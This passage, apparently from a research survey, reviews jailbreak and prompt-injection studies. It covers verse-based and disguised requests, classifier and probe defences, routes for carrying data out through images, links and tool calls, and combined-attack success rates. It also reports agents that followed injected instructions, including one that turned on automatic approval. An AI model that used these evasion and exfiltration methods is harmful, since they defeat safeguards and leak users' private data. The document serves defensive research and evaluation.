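A reworded request doesn't need to be decoded. The best-known recent example is poetry. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with 20 poems they wrote in English and Italian. Each poem described a short scene and ended with a harmful request. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

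The researchers don't report how the models answered the same 20 requests in prose, so their second experiment is better evidence. They took 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark and had a language model turn each one into verse. Unsafe answers rose from 8.1% to 43.1%. The increase varied enormously by company:

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
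| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

"Universal" is too strong a word for this, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer when prompted in verse than in prose. Still, verse multiplied unsafe answers sevenfold for models from two large companies, and a change of style alone should not do that. The study covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

The scoring is open to some doubt. Three language models voted on each answer, and all three were also among the models tested. People checked a sample of 600 answers and mostly agreed with the models' votes. An answer could count as unsafe for going along with the request even if it contained nothing useful. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that language-model judges tend to overcount unsafe answers.

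The study also can't show which features of a poem make the attack work. It didn't separate the effects of metre, metaphor and storytelling, and a scene in verse gives the request a fictional setting as well as disguising it. The study included no separate filters, so its results are evidence about safety training rather than filters.

Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models were safer, with unsafe rates on the 20 poems of 10% for GPT-5, 5% for the mini version and 0% for nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to. If that is right, the same weakness that protects a small model would make it a worse filter, because it would pass the poem on to a larger model that understands it.

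Simple rewording can be enough to evade a filter. In EchoLeak, an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, the injected email got past a classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and phrasing them as routine steps. Damianakis and Psounis don't count this as obfuscation.

### Split requests and disguised answers

Some disguises work because a filter checks only part of the conversation. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* system (2025) used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Both were trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later testing found in this design.

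In the first, the attacker scatters a request through a longer, harmless-looking text for the model to put together, so the prompt classifier finds no complete request to flag. In the second, the attacker gets the model to use innocent names for what it describes. If a cake recipe uses "snow" to mean sugar, the meaning is clear from the request, but a classifier that processes only the recipe may misinterpret it.

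Such disguises also make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult four-option science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. This is a serious drawback for an attacker who needs expert instructions to be correct, though the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. The loss would probably matter less in prompt injection, where the goal may be as simple as forwarding an email.

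### Reading the question and the answer together

To fix both weaknesses, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then uses it as context to check the answer as the model writes. They later reduced the computation the system needed in two steps and paid people to attack each version. They counted a method as a high-risk success if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

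| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk successes | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a better one if needed | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

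The exchange classifier halved the attack success rate but cost 50% more to run, mostly because of the harmless conversations it inspected. In the next version, a cheaper classifier screened all traffic and passed only about 10% to a more accurate one. A fairly high error rate was acceptable in the cheaper classifier because it referred suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them itself.

The final version starts with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations and not the text. At each token t, it computes:

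pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

ψₜ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For one mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined their two scores with nearly equal weight.

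A probe may also narrow the reading gap. It uses the protected model's own activations, which may already contain some trace of a disguised request if the model has understood it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The savings are much better established than the gain in robustness. If the final system had been no stronger than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk successes on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't quite. The versions also protected different models, and the payment rules and questions changed between tests. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no one found a method that got the final system to answer all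 eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to prompt injection. Anthropic's classifiers detect a few subjects that are forbidden no matter who asks. An instruction to forward an email may be legitimate if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page, so a classifier has to take into account the instruction's source as well as its meaning.

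### False alarms and the price of a better filter

Every way of disguising an attack also has innocent uses. People write in Amharic, send emoji and compose poems. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* that a ban on encoded text would block programmers fixing encoding errors and students learning cryptography. A filter could instead decode text before inspecting it, but it would have to recognise the encoding, and there is no complete list of encodings to check against.

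False alarms are common on test sets. On one measure in the *Exstill* comparison, the developers' guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while three public guards flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Anthropic's rates are far lower, partly because they come from real traffic, most of which is unrelated to forbidden subjects. Even a rate of 0.05%, though, means 500 flags per million queries.

Accuracy on harmless text and resistance to attack can improve together. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reports that adding artificial examples of harmless topics to the training data improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier learned the boundary more precisely. In preliminary tests, retraining on harmless topics that an earlier version had blocked too often also reduced false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first published system still refused 0.38%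 of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, and they considered both figures obstacles to using it.

A defender can also run a filter about as capable as the model it protects. Fairoze and colleagues tested 14 guard models. The strongest, a large reasoning model, detected all the disguised text but took up to 70 times as long as the fast classifiers.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that can be made quickly but hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and recover the instruction inside, but a faster filter can't solve it in time to distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

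The result depends on such puzzles existing, and Ball and colleagues built the models in the proof specially to solve them. It doesn't show that any particular commercial model has this weakness, or that a fast filter can't stop most attacks. In practice, they argue, a filter that uses little enough computing power to be worthwhile may miss what the model can read, while a filter as powerful as the model must itself be made safe.

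Escalation eases the dilemma because only a small share of traffic needs the compute-heavy check, but it works only if the lighter first stage flags the disguised text. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters outside the model. A probe uses the model's internals, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but it isn't guaranteed to detect a harmful request in every form the model can understand.

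## Add-ons: constraints on the answer and routes for data to leave

An attack can get past a filter and persuade the model but still fail at the last step. The model may stop to ask the user for permission, or it may read a private file but have no way to send it to the attacker. Add-ons are extra elements that deal with such obstacles. They are the least settled of the scheme's four parts, and Haddix himself doesn't use the category consistently.

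### Two examples with different jobs

Haddix's talks include add-ons, which he calls utilities, but his published taxonomy has a category called inputs instead. *Prompt Injection Taxonomy*, the project page for an early version, lists only intents, techniques and evasions.

Video Highlight's interview summary calls the rewording aid for image requests a utility, but it calls link smuggling a technique. Link smuggling sends private data out inside a web address. OWASP's *Prompt Injection Testing*, a test procedure based on Haddix's taxonomy, lists link smuggling as an evasion.

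A tester uses the rewording aid before an attack, to write its text, and the result is ordinary filter evasion. Link smuggling, the other example, matters only after the model has complied. Metasploit, the model for Haddix's scheme, has auxiliary modules for supporting jobs such as scanning a network, so he may have meant utilities to be a tester's tools rather than parts of the attack text.

If the rewording aid counts as evasion, add-ons have two remaining functions that the other parts don't obviously cover: controlling the form of the answer and providing a route for the result to leave.

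### Controlling the answer

Damianakis and Psounis put constraints on the answer in their own class, output coercion, which has three techniques. Response priming dictates how the answer, or the reasoning before it, begins. For example, an attacker might use a web page to tell an assistant to open its summary with the title of a flan recipe. Refusal suppression forbids the model to refuse, apologise, add warnings, ask for confirmation or reason before answering. A forced format sets the structure of the whole answer, perhaps as a table with no room for comment.

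Response priming is a constraint on the answer, an instruction about what the assistant should write next. It is easy to confuse with imitated formatting, such as text made to look as if the assistant has already started its answer.

Priming exploits the way a model writes. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the context C and on the answer so far:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | C) = P(y₁ | C) × P(y₂ | C, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | C, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

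A refusal usually comes in the first few words. Suppose a model would begin nine out of ten answers to some request by refusing. Once it has written the recipe's title, a refusal is less likely, because texts that start with a recipe's title rarely turn into refusals. The model therefore tends to carry on with the recipe. This is a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, since training to continue text plausibly now works against training to refuse.

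Refusal suppression, in which an attacker forbids apologies or warnings, relies on the fact that a model can usually omit them without changing the rest of its answer. What an agent says can even contradict what it does, as in the cases where Bonás and colleagues' models objected but still made the harmful call.

There is little direct evidence of how much these constraints help an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis describe the tendency to continue but don't measure it. Some indirect support comes from GCG, an automated attack that searches for meaningless strings that make a model begin its answer by agreeing. Its designers probably wouldn't have chosen that target if the opening made no difference. Meincke and colleagues' commitment result is also consistent with this, though it involves a whole earlier answer rather than a few opening words.

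Damianakis and Psounis found constraints on the answer in 391 of 4,663 templates from ready-made test sets (8.4%) and in 11.8% of the LLMail-Inject sample, almost always alongside other classes. After a correction for labelling errors, the uncertainty ranges for the two shares overlap slightly, so it isn't clear that attackers use constraints more against a live defence.

The first figure also depends heavily on one benchmark, PIArena, which supplies about 280 of the 391 templates. Six of the thirteen benchmarks, including AgentDojo, have none, so AgentDojo scores don't measure how well a defence handles constraints on the answer.

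### Checks on the answer

Damianakis and Psounis name three countermeasures for this class but don't test them: classifiers that inspect the output, limits on pre-written openings, and format checks.

An output classifier checks what the model wrote, so a cooperative opening doesn't help the attacker get past it. The best-measured example is the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested, although it looks for a few forbidden subjects rather than injection. Attackers can also use a format constraint as filter evasion against this check, by demanding the answer in another language or spelled backwards.

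Some services let a developer write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. This is useful for setting the answer's format, but it also lets anyone with that access guarantee a cooperative opening. A provider can restrict the feature, but this does little against a malicious web page, because the page's author can only ask the model to write the opening itself.

A format check is a short program that rejects any answer without the expected structure. If the recruiter's assistant must return a whole number from 1 to 10, the check blocks a paragraph of praise or a web link, but it accepts an undeserved 10. It also can't stop data from leaving through output it doesn't inspect. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* shows that a chatbot limited to templated replies can still leak its system prompt.

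The model can't simply ignore demands about format, since developers routinely make them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should follow exact formats when another program will read the answer.

A ban on asking the user is easier to defeat, because software outside the model can ask instead. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation among the fixed rules that Google applies around its Gemini model. Injected text can't override such a rule if the model can't change it. In a 2025 attack on GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, the agent followed an injected instruction to turn on automatic approval, which let it run code.

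### How data leaves

An attacker who wants private data needs a way to receive it. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a common method that uses Markdown, a text-formatting notation that many chat applications use to display answers. The injected text gets the model to include an image in its answer, with a web address that points to the attacker's server and contains the private data. The application requests that address to display the image, and the server records the request, including the data. The user doesn't have to click anything, and there doesn't have to be a real image at the address.

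PromptArmor, a security company, documented a case in which a user gave a chat assistant a confidential file of quarterly revenue and costs. The user then added a harmless-looking website of customer reviews and asked how to win back a customer who had left a bad one. The site contained hidden instructions, and the assistant began to build a malicious image of this kind.

Images are only one of the routes.

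| Route | What requests the address | What the user must do | Most direct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | The program that displays the answer | Nothing | Don't load outside images |
| Link in the answer | The user's browser | Click | Remove outside links or show where they lead |
| Link preview in a chat program | The chat program | Nothing | Turn off previews for text written by a model |
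| Tool call | The agent | Nothing | Restrict the addresses the tool can open |

An attack on the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace chat program, used the second route. Someone could plant text in a public channel that made the assistant show a fake error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the data, so the attack depended on a user believing the message and clicking the link.

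Leaks through tool calls are harder to notice. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that automatically receives a preview of any web page it is about to use, including the page's title and a short extract. In a closed test environment, instructions in the preview led the agent to send out private information from its context in web requests, even when the final answer showed no sign of a leak. An output classifier that inspects only the answer would miss such a leak.

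An agent is dangerous when it has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Damianakis and Psounis report that practitioners assume that no behaviour of the model can make such an agent safe. Outside communication is often the easiest of the three to remove. An email assistant is of little use if it can't read private messages or messages from strangers, but it can still do most of its job without loading images from unknown servers.

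### Closing the routes

If an application never loads outside images, they can't be used to send data out, however the attacker words the text. But the application then can't show legitimate outside images, so vendors often allow images from a list of approved addresses.

Approving a domain is safe only if outsiders can't read the data sent there, and lists of approved domains have failed for this reason. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* summarises a finding that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. ChatGPT loaded images only from approved domains, but one belonged to a storage service where anyone could open an account and log the requests, so an attacker could receive the data there. EchoLeak also got data out through an approved address, and an attack on Anthropic's Claude steered the agent to an approved upload service.

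Anthropic used a stricter rule for web_fetch, Claude's tool for opening web pages. According to Willison, the tool could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. This reliably blocks addresses the model makes up by adding private data to the end.

Ayush Paul found a gap in the rule. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so a site could offer Claude a series of links and learn the data from the ones it chose. Each choice among k links conveys up to log₂ k bits, or five bits for 32 links. Willison reports that Anthropic has closed the gap.

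CamoLeak, a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, applied the same idea to images. The injected text asked for an answer that spelled out the data in images, one per character, so each image request leaked one character. An allowlist of addresses doesn't prevent this if the attacker can see which listed addresses the system requests and in what order.

Google's published account is less specific. Gavish names URL sanitisation, which generally means removing or altering unsafe web addresses, and policies on tool chaining, which limit how an agent can combine its tools. Such a policy might stop an agent from sending a message straight after reading a stranger's document. Google manages these rules centrally and can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. It measures improvements by simulating attacks with and without them, but Gavish gives no figures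 for these rules. The public evidence therefore supports the reasoning behind blocking addresses much better than it supports any estimate of how many attacks the vendors' versions stop.

### Whether add-ons need a category of their own

The main argument for a separate category is that an add-on works with any intent. A tester can add the same ban on refusals to a request for a password, a poem or a phishing email, so it seems sensible to store the ban separately.

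Other parts of an attack are just as reusable, though. Lu mentions role-play and refusal suppression in the same list of techniques, and Lasso describes techniques as "intent-agnostic". Routes for data to leave are not reusable in this sense, since they help only an attacker who wants data. Defining add-ons by reusability would therefore include every role and cipher but exclude these routes, which are one of the two functions the category is supposed to contain.

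The argument against making add-ons a separate category is that each example already fits into another one. Haddix's published taxonomy divides them between techniques and evasions, and Parker and colleagues treat refusal suppression as an ordinary technique. Damianakis and Psounis count the links and images that carry data out as part of delivery.

Some of these classifications are awkward. A demand for a two-sentence answer isn't really framing, because it doesn't give a reason to comply or change the situation. Link smuggling may disguise the data, but it doesn't have to if nothing inspects the address, so evasion isn't essential to it. Placement describes where text enters a system and doesn't cover where data leaves.

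Even so, the argument against putting both under one heading is stronger. Constraints on the answer act on the model, while routes for data depend on the application around it, and a fix for one usually does nothing about the other. The constraints fit better as a named group of techniques, which is how PIAtlas treats them. The routes belong next to placement, as a list of ways data can leave the system to match Haddix's list of its inputs. The two labels would still sometimes overlap, because in CamoLeak the demand for an answer made only of images was both the constraint and the route for the data.

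## Combining the parts in one prompt

Attackers often use several parts at once. The designer's page could contain a plain instruction to give a high rating, a claim that the head of recruitment has approved the rating, and a demand to reply with just a single number. In published experiments, combining parts usually raised the success rate, but by less than the most striking figures suggest. On some models, the extra parts didn't help.

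### Early experiments

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. Participants had to make an application print a fixed sentence or reveal a hidden key, although its instructions were to do something else, such as translate text into Spanish. They solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji.

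The organisers call a prompt with two or more instructions a compound instruction attack, and they report that almost all the injections they collected were of this kind. Because the output had to match the target exactly, a participant might add an instruction to leave off the full stop. When ChatGPT printed the right sentence but then kept writing, one team added thousands of tokens of padding so that the model had room for only a very short reply.

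This definition of a combination is loose, because two plain instructions in one text count as a compound attack even though PIAtlas would put both instructions in the same class. The competition didn't compare compound prompts with single instructions, so its results can't show how much the extra instructions helped.

Wei and colleagues made that comparison for jailbreaks in the same year. They took 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, tried 30 ways of wording them, and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

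| Version of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusing | 25% | 16% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Opening, ban and encoding together | 56% | 66% |
| The same, plus a required writing style | 69% | 84% |
| The same, plus a website format and further constraints | 94% | 81% |

The three-part combination worked more often than any of its parts alone on both models. If each part were tried separately and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), or 61% for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude. The combination did worse than that on GPT-4 by about two of the 32 requests, and better on Claude by about six. With so few requests, these differences don't establish a general rule.

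Adding more parts improved the attack more on GPT-4 than on Claude. On a larger set of 317 requests, the longest combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 86% without the website format. On Claude, it succeeded 87% of the time with the website format and 89% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

The encoding test gives the clearest sign that parts can strengthen each other. On GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, asking only for an encoded answer worked 6%, and doing both worked 34%. On Claude, the figures were 0%, 3% and 38%. Wei and colleagues infer that the readable first words of a model's answer help it refuse, and that encoding the answer removes them.

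*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the more general hypothesis that safety training may teach a model to resist each technique separately but not in combination, so techniques that fail alone may succeed together. The encoding result is also consistent with this hypothesis. Showing how common such effects are would require testing every subset of the parts on current models.

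### An injected prompt as a string of pieces

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal account of prompt injection. In one example, a hiring application asks a model whether a CV shows enough experience. The application's instruction is sᵗ and its data, here the CV, is xᵗ. Without an attack, the application receives f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where f is the model and ⊕ joins two pieces of text.

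The attacker wants the model to do a different task, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. An attack is a function A that builds a compromised version of the data:

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The simplest attack adds the new task to the end of the CV, so x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ. Three others insert one more piece before the new task: a separator such as a line break (c), a fake answer that makes the original task look finished (r), or a sentence that cancels earlier instructions (i). The combined attack uses all of them:

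x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ

Liu and colleagues tested the five attacks with seven ordinary language tasks, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar. Each task served both as the application's task and as the attacker's, which gives 49 pairings. They scored how well the model performed the attacker's task on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's averages were:

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| New task only | 0.62 |
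| With a cancelling sentence | 0.65 |
| With a separator | 0.66 |
| With a fake answer | 0.70 |
| All pieces combined | About 0.75 |

The combined attack gained about 0.05 over its best single ingredient. The gain was small partly because there was almost no room for improvement: GPT-4 scored only 0.76 on average when given the attacker's tasks directly, without an application. The plain version of the attack, with no extra pieces, already reached four fifths of that score.

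The result held across models, but it is dated. The GPT-4 tests put the untrusted data in the user's message, which a model should normally follow, rather than in a lower-ranked tool result. Khodayari and colleagues later tested injected texts from real web pages and found a success rate of 1.6%, which suggests that much has changed, though their texts and tasks were different.

The word "combined" is also out of date. Damianakis and Psounis place all the templates in the public version of this benchmark in two of their six classes, instruction manipulation and imitated formatting. The combined attack contains no disguise, no reason to comply and no fictional setting, so a defence that stops it may never have been tested against those parts.

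### How many parts attackers use

Damianakis and Psounis provide the best count of combinations. Across 4,663 templates from thirteen test sets, the median template uses two classes and three techniques. Only 38.3% use a single class, 77% use one or two, and none uses more than five.

These figures slightly overstate how much templates combine classes, because 99.2% of them count as instruction manipulation. Excluding that class, roughly 38% of templates have no class, 39% have one, and 23% have two or more, such as a disguise and a reason to comply.

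The near-universal label also helps explain why some parts seldom appear alone. Obfuscation is the only class in 4 of the 252 templates that use it, and constraints on the answer are the only class in 3 of the 391 that use them.

The most frequent pair, instruction manipulation with imitated formatting, appears in 1,633 templates. Because nearly all templates use instruction manipulation, this count shows little more than how common imitated formatting is. Pairs without instruction manipulation are more informative. Social engineering and scenario framing occur together in 482 templates, compared with about 190 expected by chance from their separate frequencies. Imitated formatting and social engineering occur together in 428, slightly fewer than the roughly 490 expected by chance.

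Even the large excess of prompts in public data that combine social engineering with scenario framing probably reflects mainly the style of one test set, BrowseSafe, a collection of attacks on browsing agents. BrowseSafe uses social engineering in 82% of its 1,079 templates and scenario framing in 51%, so about 450 templates would contain both by chance alone.

Attackers in the LLMail-Inject competition combined an average of about 3.3 classes per template, compared with about 1.9 in the ready-made test sets. These averages come from adding up the shares of templates in each class. The competition's attackers used obfuscation in 69% of their texts and social engineering in 67%. Most submissions failed, however, and the counts don't compare success by number of classes, so they show only what people tried.

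Real incidents look more like the test sets. None of the thirteen that Damianakis and Psounis examined needed more than three classes, and the average was again about 1.9. The attack on Slack's assistant, for example, paired an instruction with a fake error message. Public incidents are a small and biased sample, but they show that a simple attack can do damage.

### A success rate that came from a formula

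The highest recent figure for a combination is 97.6%, which *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) gives for obfuscation paired with an emotional appeal. The methods section shows that this figure was calculated rather than measured, although the abstract lists it among the experimental findings.

Wang wrote 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of attack, and ran them against a simulated email assistant with no filter and with three increasingly strict ones. An attack counted as a success if the filter let it through, regardless of whether a model would have obeyed it, so all ten kinds scored 1.00 when there was no filter. Against the strictest filter, obfuscation scored 0.76 (19 of 25 prompts) and emotional appeals scored 0.44 (11 of 25).

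For pairs, Wang used this formula:

ASR(A with B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) + ε

P(A) and P(B) are the two separate rates. The last term, ε, is a "synergy bonus" between 0.04 and 0.14, which Wang set higher for kinds of attack that seem to work differently. For the top pair, the first three terms give 0.76 + 0.44 − 0.334 = 0.866, and the bonus adds 0.110.

The same arithmetic reproduces the rest of Wang's top five, all of which include obfuscation.

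| Paired with obfuscation | Before the bonus | Bonus | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 0.866 | 0.110 | 0.976 |
| Flattery and rewards | 0.875 | 0.083 | 0.958 |
| False claim that the task is finished | 0.837 | 0.104 | 0.941 |
| Instruction split into pieces | 0.885 | 0.054 | 0.939 |
| Threats | 0.837 | 0.075 | 0.912 |

Without the bonus, the winning pair drops to third place and the pair with splitting comes first. Wang interprets the list as evidence that obfuscation and behavioural attacks complement each other, but the bonus is based on that assumption. Obfuscation is in every listed pair simply because it has by far the highest individual score. The strongest pair without it would reach only 0.89 even with the largest possible bonus. The formula could also give some pairs a "rate" above 100%.

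A more basic problem is that the formula describes the wrong event, even without the bonus. P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) is the chance that at least one of two independent attempts gets through. A combined prompt is a single attempt, and the filter can block it because of either part. If the filter ran a separate, independent check for each part, the combined prompt would pass only when both checks missed, with a probability of 0.76 × 0.44, or about 0.33.

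The true figure could be higher than that, since encoding an emotional appeal may hide it from the filter along with the rest of the prompt. It could also be lower than 0.76 if the appeal gave the filter something extra to detect. Only a test of combined prompts could settle this, and until someone runs one, the 97.6% shouldn't count as evidence about how well attacks combine.

The measured scores for single attacks also need some caution. Wang describes the strictest filter as the middle one plus an extra check, which should only be able to block more, yet it let through slightly more obfuscated prompts than the middle one (0.76 against 0.72).

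### Combining is different from repeating

The formula for at least one success applies to an attacker who tries repeatedly. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found is mostly an example of this. In its 24 injection attempts, the attackers gave an AI reviewer essentially the same order, to approve the advertisement, in many forms. They made some copies invisible, encoded others, repeated the order in several languages, and had a script assemble one copy after the page loaded. They also labelled these layers in the page's code.

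Unit 42 explains that if only one copy gets past a security tool, the instruction may still reach the model. Some of the copies also combine parts. One hidden text imitates a change of system instructions and claims that a compliance team has already checked the advertisement. The 24 copies are separate attempts, though, and repeating a one-part attack 24 times would not add any parts to it.

If each of the 24 copies had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one would work 38% of the time. But the copies share a page, a goal and a reader, so they will tend to fail together. Repetition also gives a detector more chances to catch the attack. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the page would raise at least one 92% of the time. Unit 42's data doesn't show which effect was stronger, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working advertisement checker.

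Wei and colleagues' results distinguish more clearly between putting more into one prompt and trying different attacks. On the 317 requests, the best single combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude. Trying three different attacks on each request, and counting it as answered if any of them worked, raised the figures to 96% and 99%.

### How an extra part can weaken an attack

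A part added to an attack can reveal it. One detector that Liu and colleagues tested tells the model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect data. If the model doesn't repeat the code, it has probably followed instructions in the data instead, and the detector reports an attack.

On average this detector missed only about 4% of the combined attacks. It missed about 14% of plain injected tasks, 19% of those with a fake answer and 31% of those with a cancelling sentence. The comparison is imperfect, because the figures for the simpler attacks cover only one of the seven injected tasks. The likely reason for the difference is that the combined attack contains two separators, and the detector caught every attack that added only a separator. A separator that helps the injected task displace the application's task also helps it displace the detector's task,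 which reveals the attack.

Adding a part makes an attack easier to detect only if the detector responds to that part, and other detectors did not benefit. One that looks for improbable text missed about 94% of the combined attacks, since they consist of ordinary sentences.

One part of a prompt can also trigger a refusal that the rest would have avoided. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a popular ready-made jailbreak that combined a role with detailed instructions succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the model refused even a harmless request inside the same jailbreak prompt.

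Finally, the model may not understand the combined prompt. The same study's combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that simple role-play prompts fooled up to 97% of the time. It gave unclear answers to 91% of encoded requests, and the combinations didn't work even when they contained a harmless question. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their combined attack tended to work better on larger models, with a correlation of 0.63 across ten models. This protection has probably faded as models have become better at understanding such prompts.

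### What happens to the answer

An attack can succeed by the usual measure and still produce a useless answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

They proposed a score that takes quality into account:

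score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, covering 17 jailbreaks. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for their new score. Such a judge would therefore overrate any combination of parts that makes the answers incoherent.

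Measuring the loss directly requires questions with known answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as maths and biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers and marked those answers. All eight jailbreaks got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

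Stronger models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and some combined several techniques. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%.

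Much of the difference came from whether a model could decode the disguised question. In a check of three models, those that decoded a question correctly also tended to answer it correctly, and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly on any model above Haiku.

The study gives some indirect evidence that adding parts makes a model's answers less accurate. The more tokens a jailbreak added to the question, the more accuracy the models lost, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The pattern held separately for jailbreaks with and without ciphers. Length is only a rough measure of the number of parts, since a single cipher can make a text much longer, and Zhu and colleagues didn't add parts one at a time. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so the accuracy loss on an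 attacker's first attempt would probably be larger than their averages.

They advise developers not to count on degraded answers as a safeguard. That seems right for questions like these, although the loss depends on the task. It averaged 21.8% across all the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed mostly recall.

Many prompt injections, like the designer's request for one high number, need neither. An injection that needs an agent to carry out a long job may be more fragile. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave an agent task to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse requests, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

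## Attack paths across turns, tools and systems

An attack path is the sequence of steps from the first injected text to the harm. An attacker can spread a request over several turns of a conversation, or write a short injection whose effects continue through an agent's tools and memory and into other systems. The designer's path is short because the hiring assistant only has to read the page and give a high rating. A longer path can do more damage, but it can also fail at more points.

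### Gradual requests and invented conversations

In a gradual attack, the attacker starts with an acceptable request and asks for slightly more in each message, often building on what the model has just written. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as a multi-turn form of commitment, a kind of social engineering. Meincke and colleagues' commitment test was a two-message version. A filter that checks each message separately may miss a gradual attack, as it may miss a request split into pieces.

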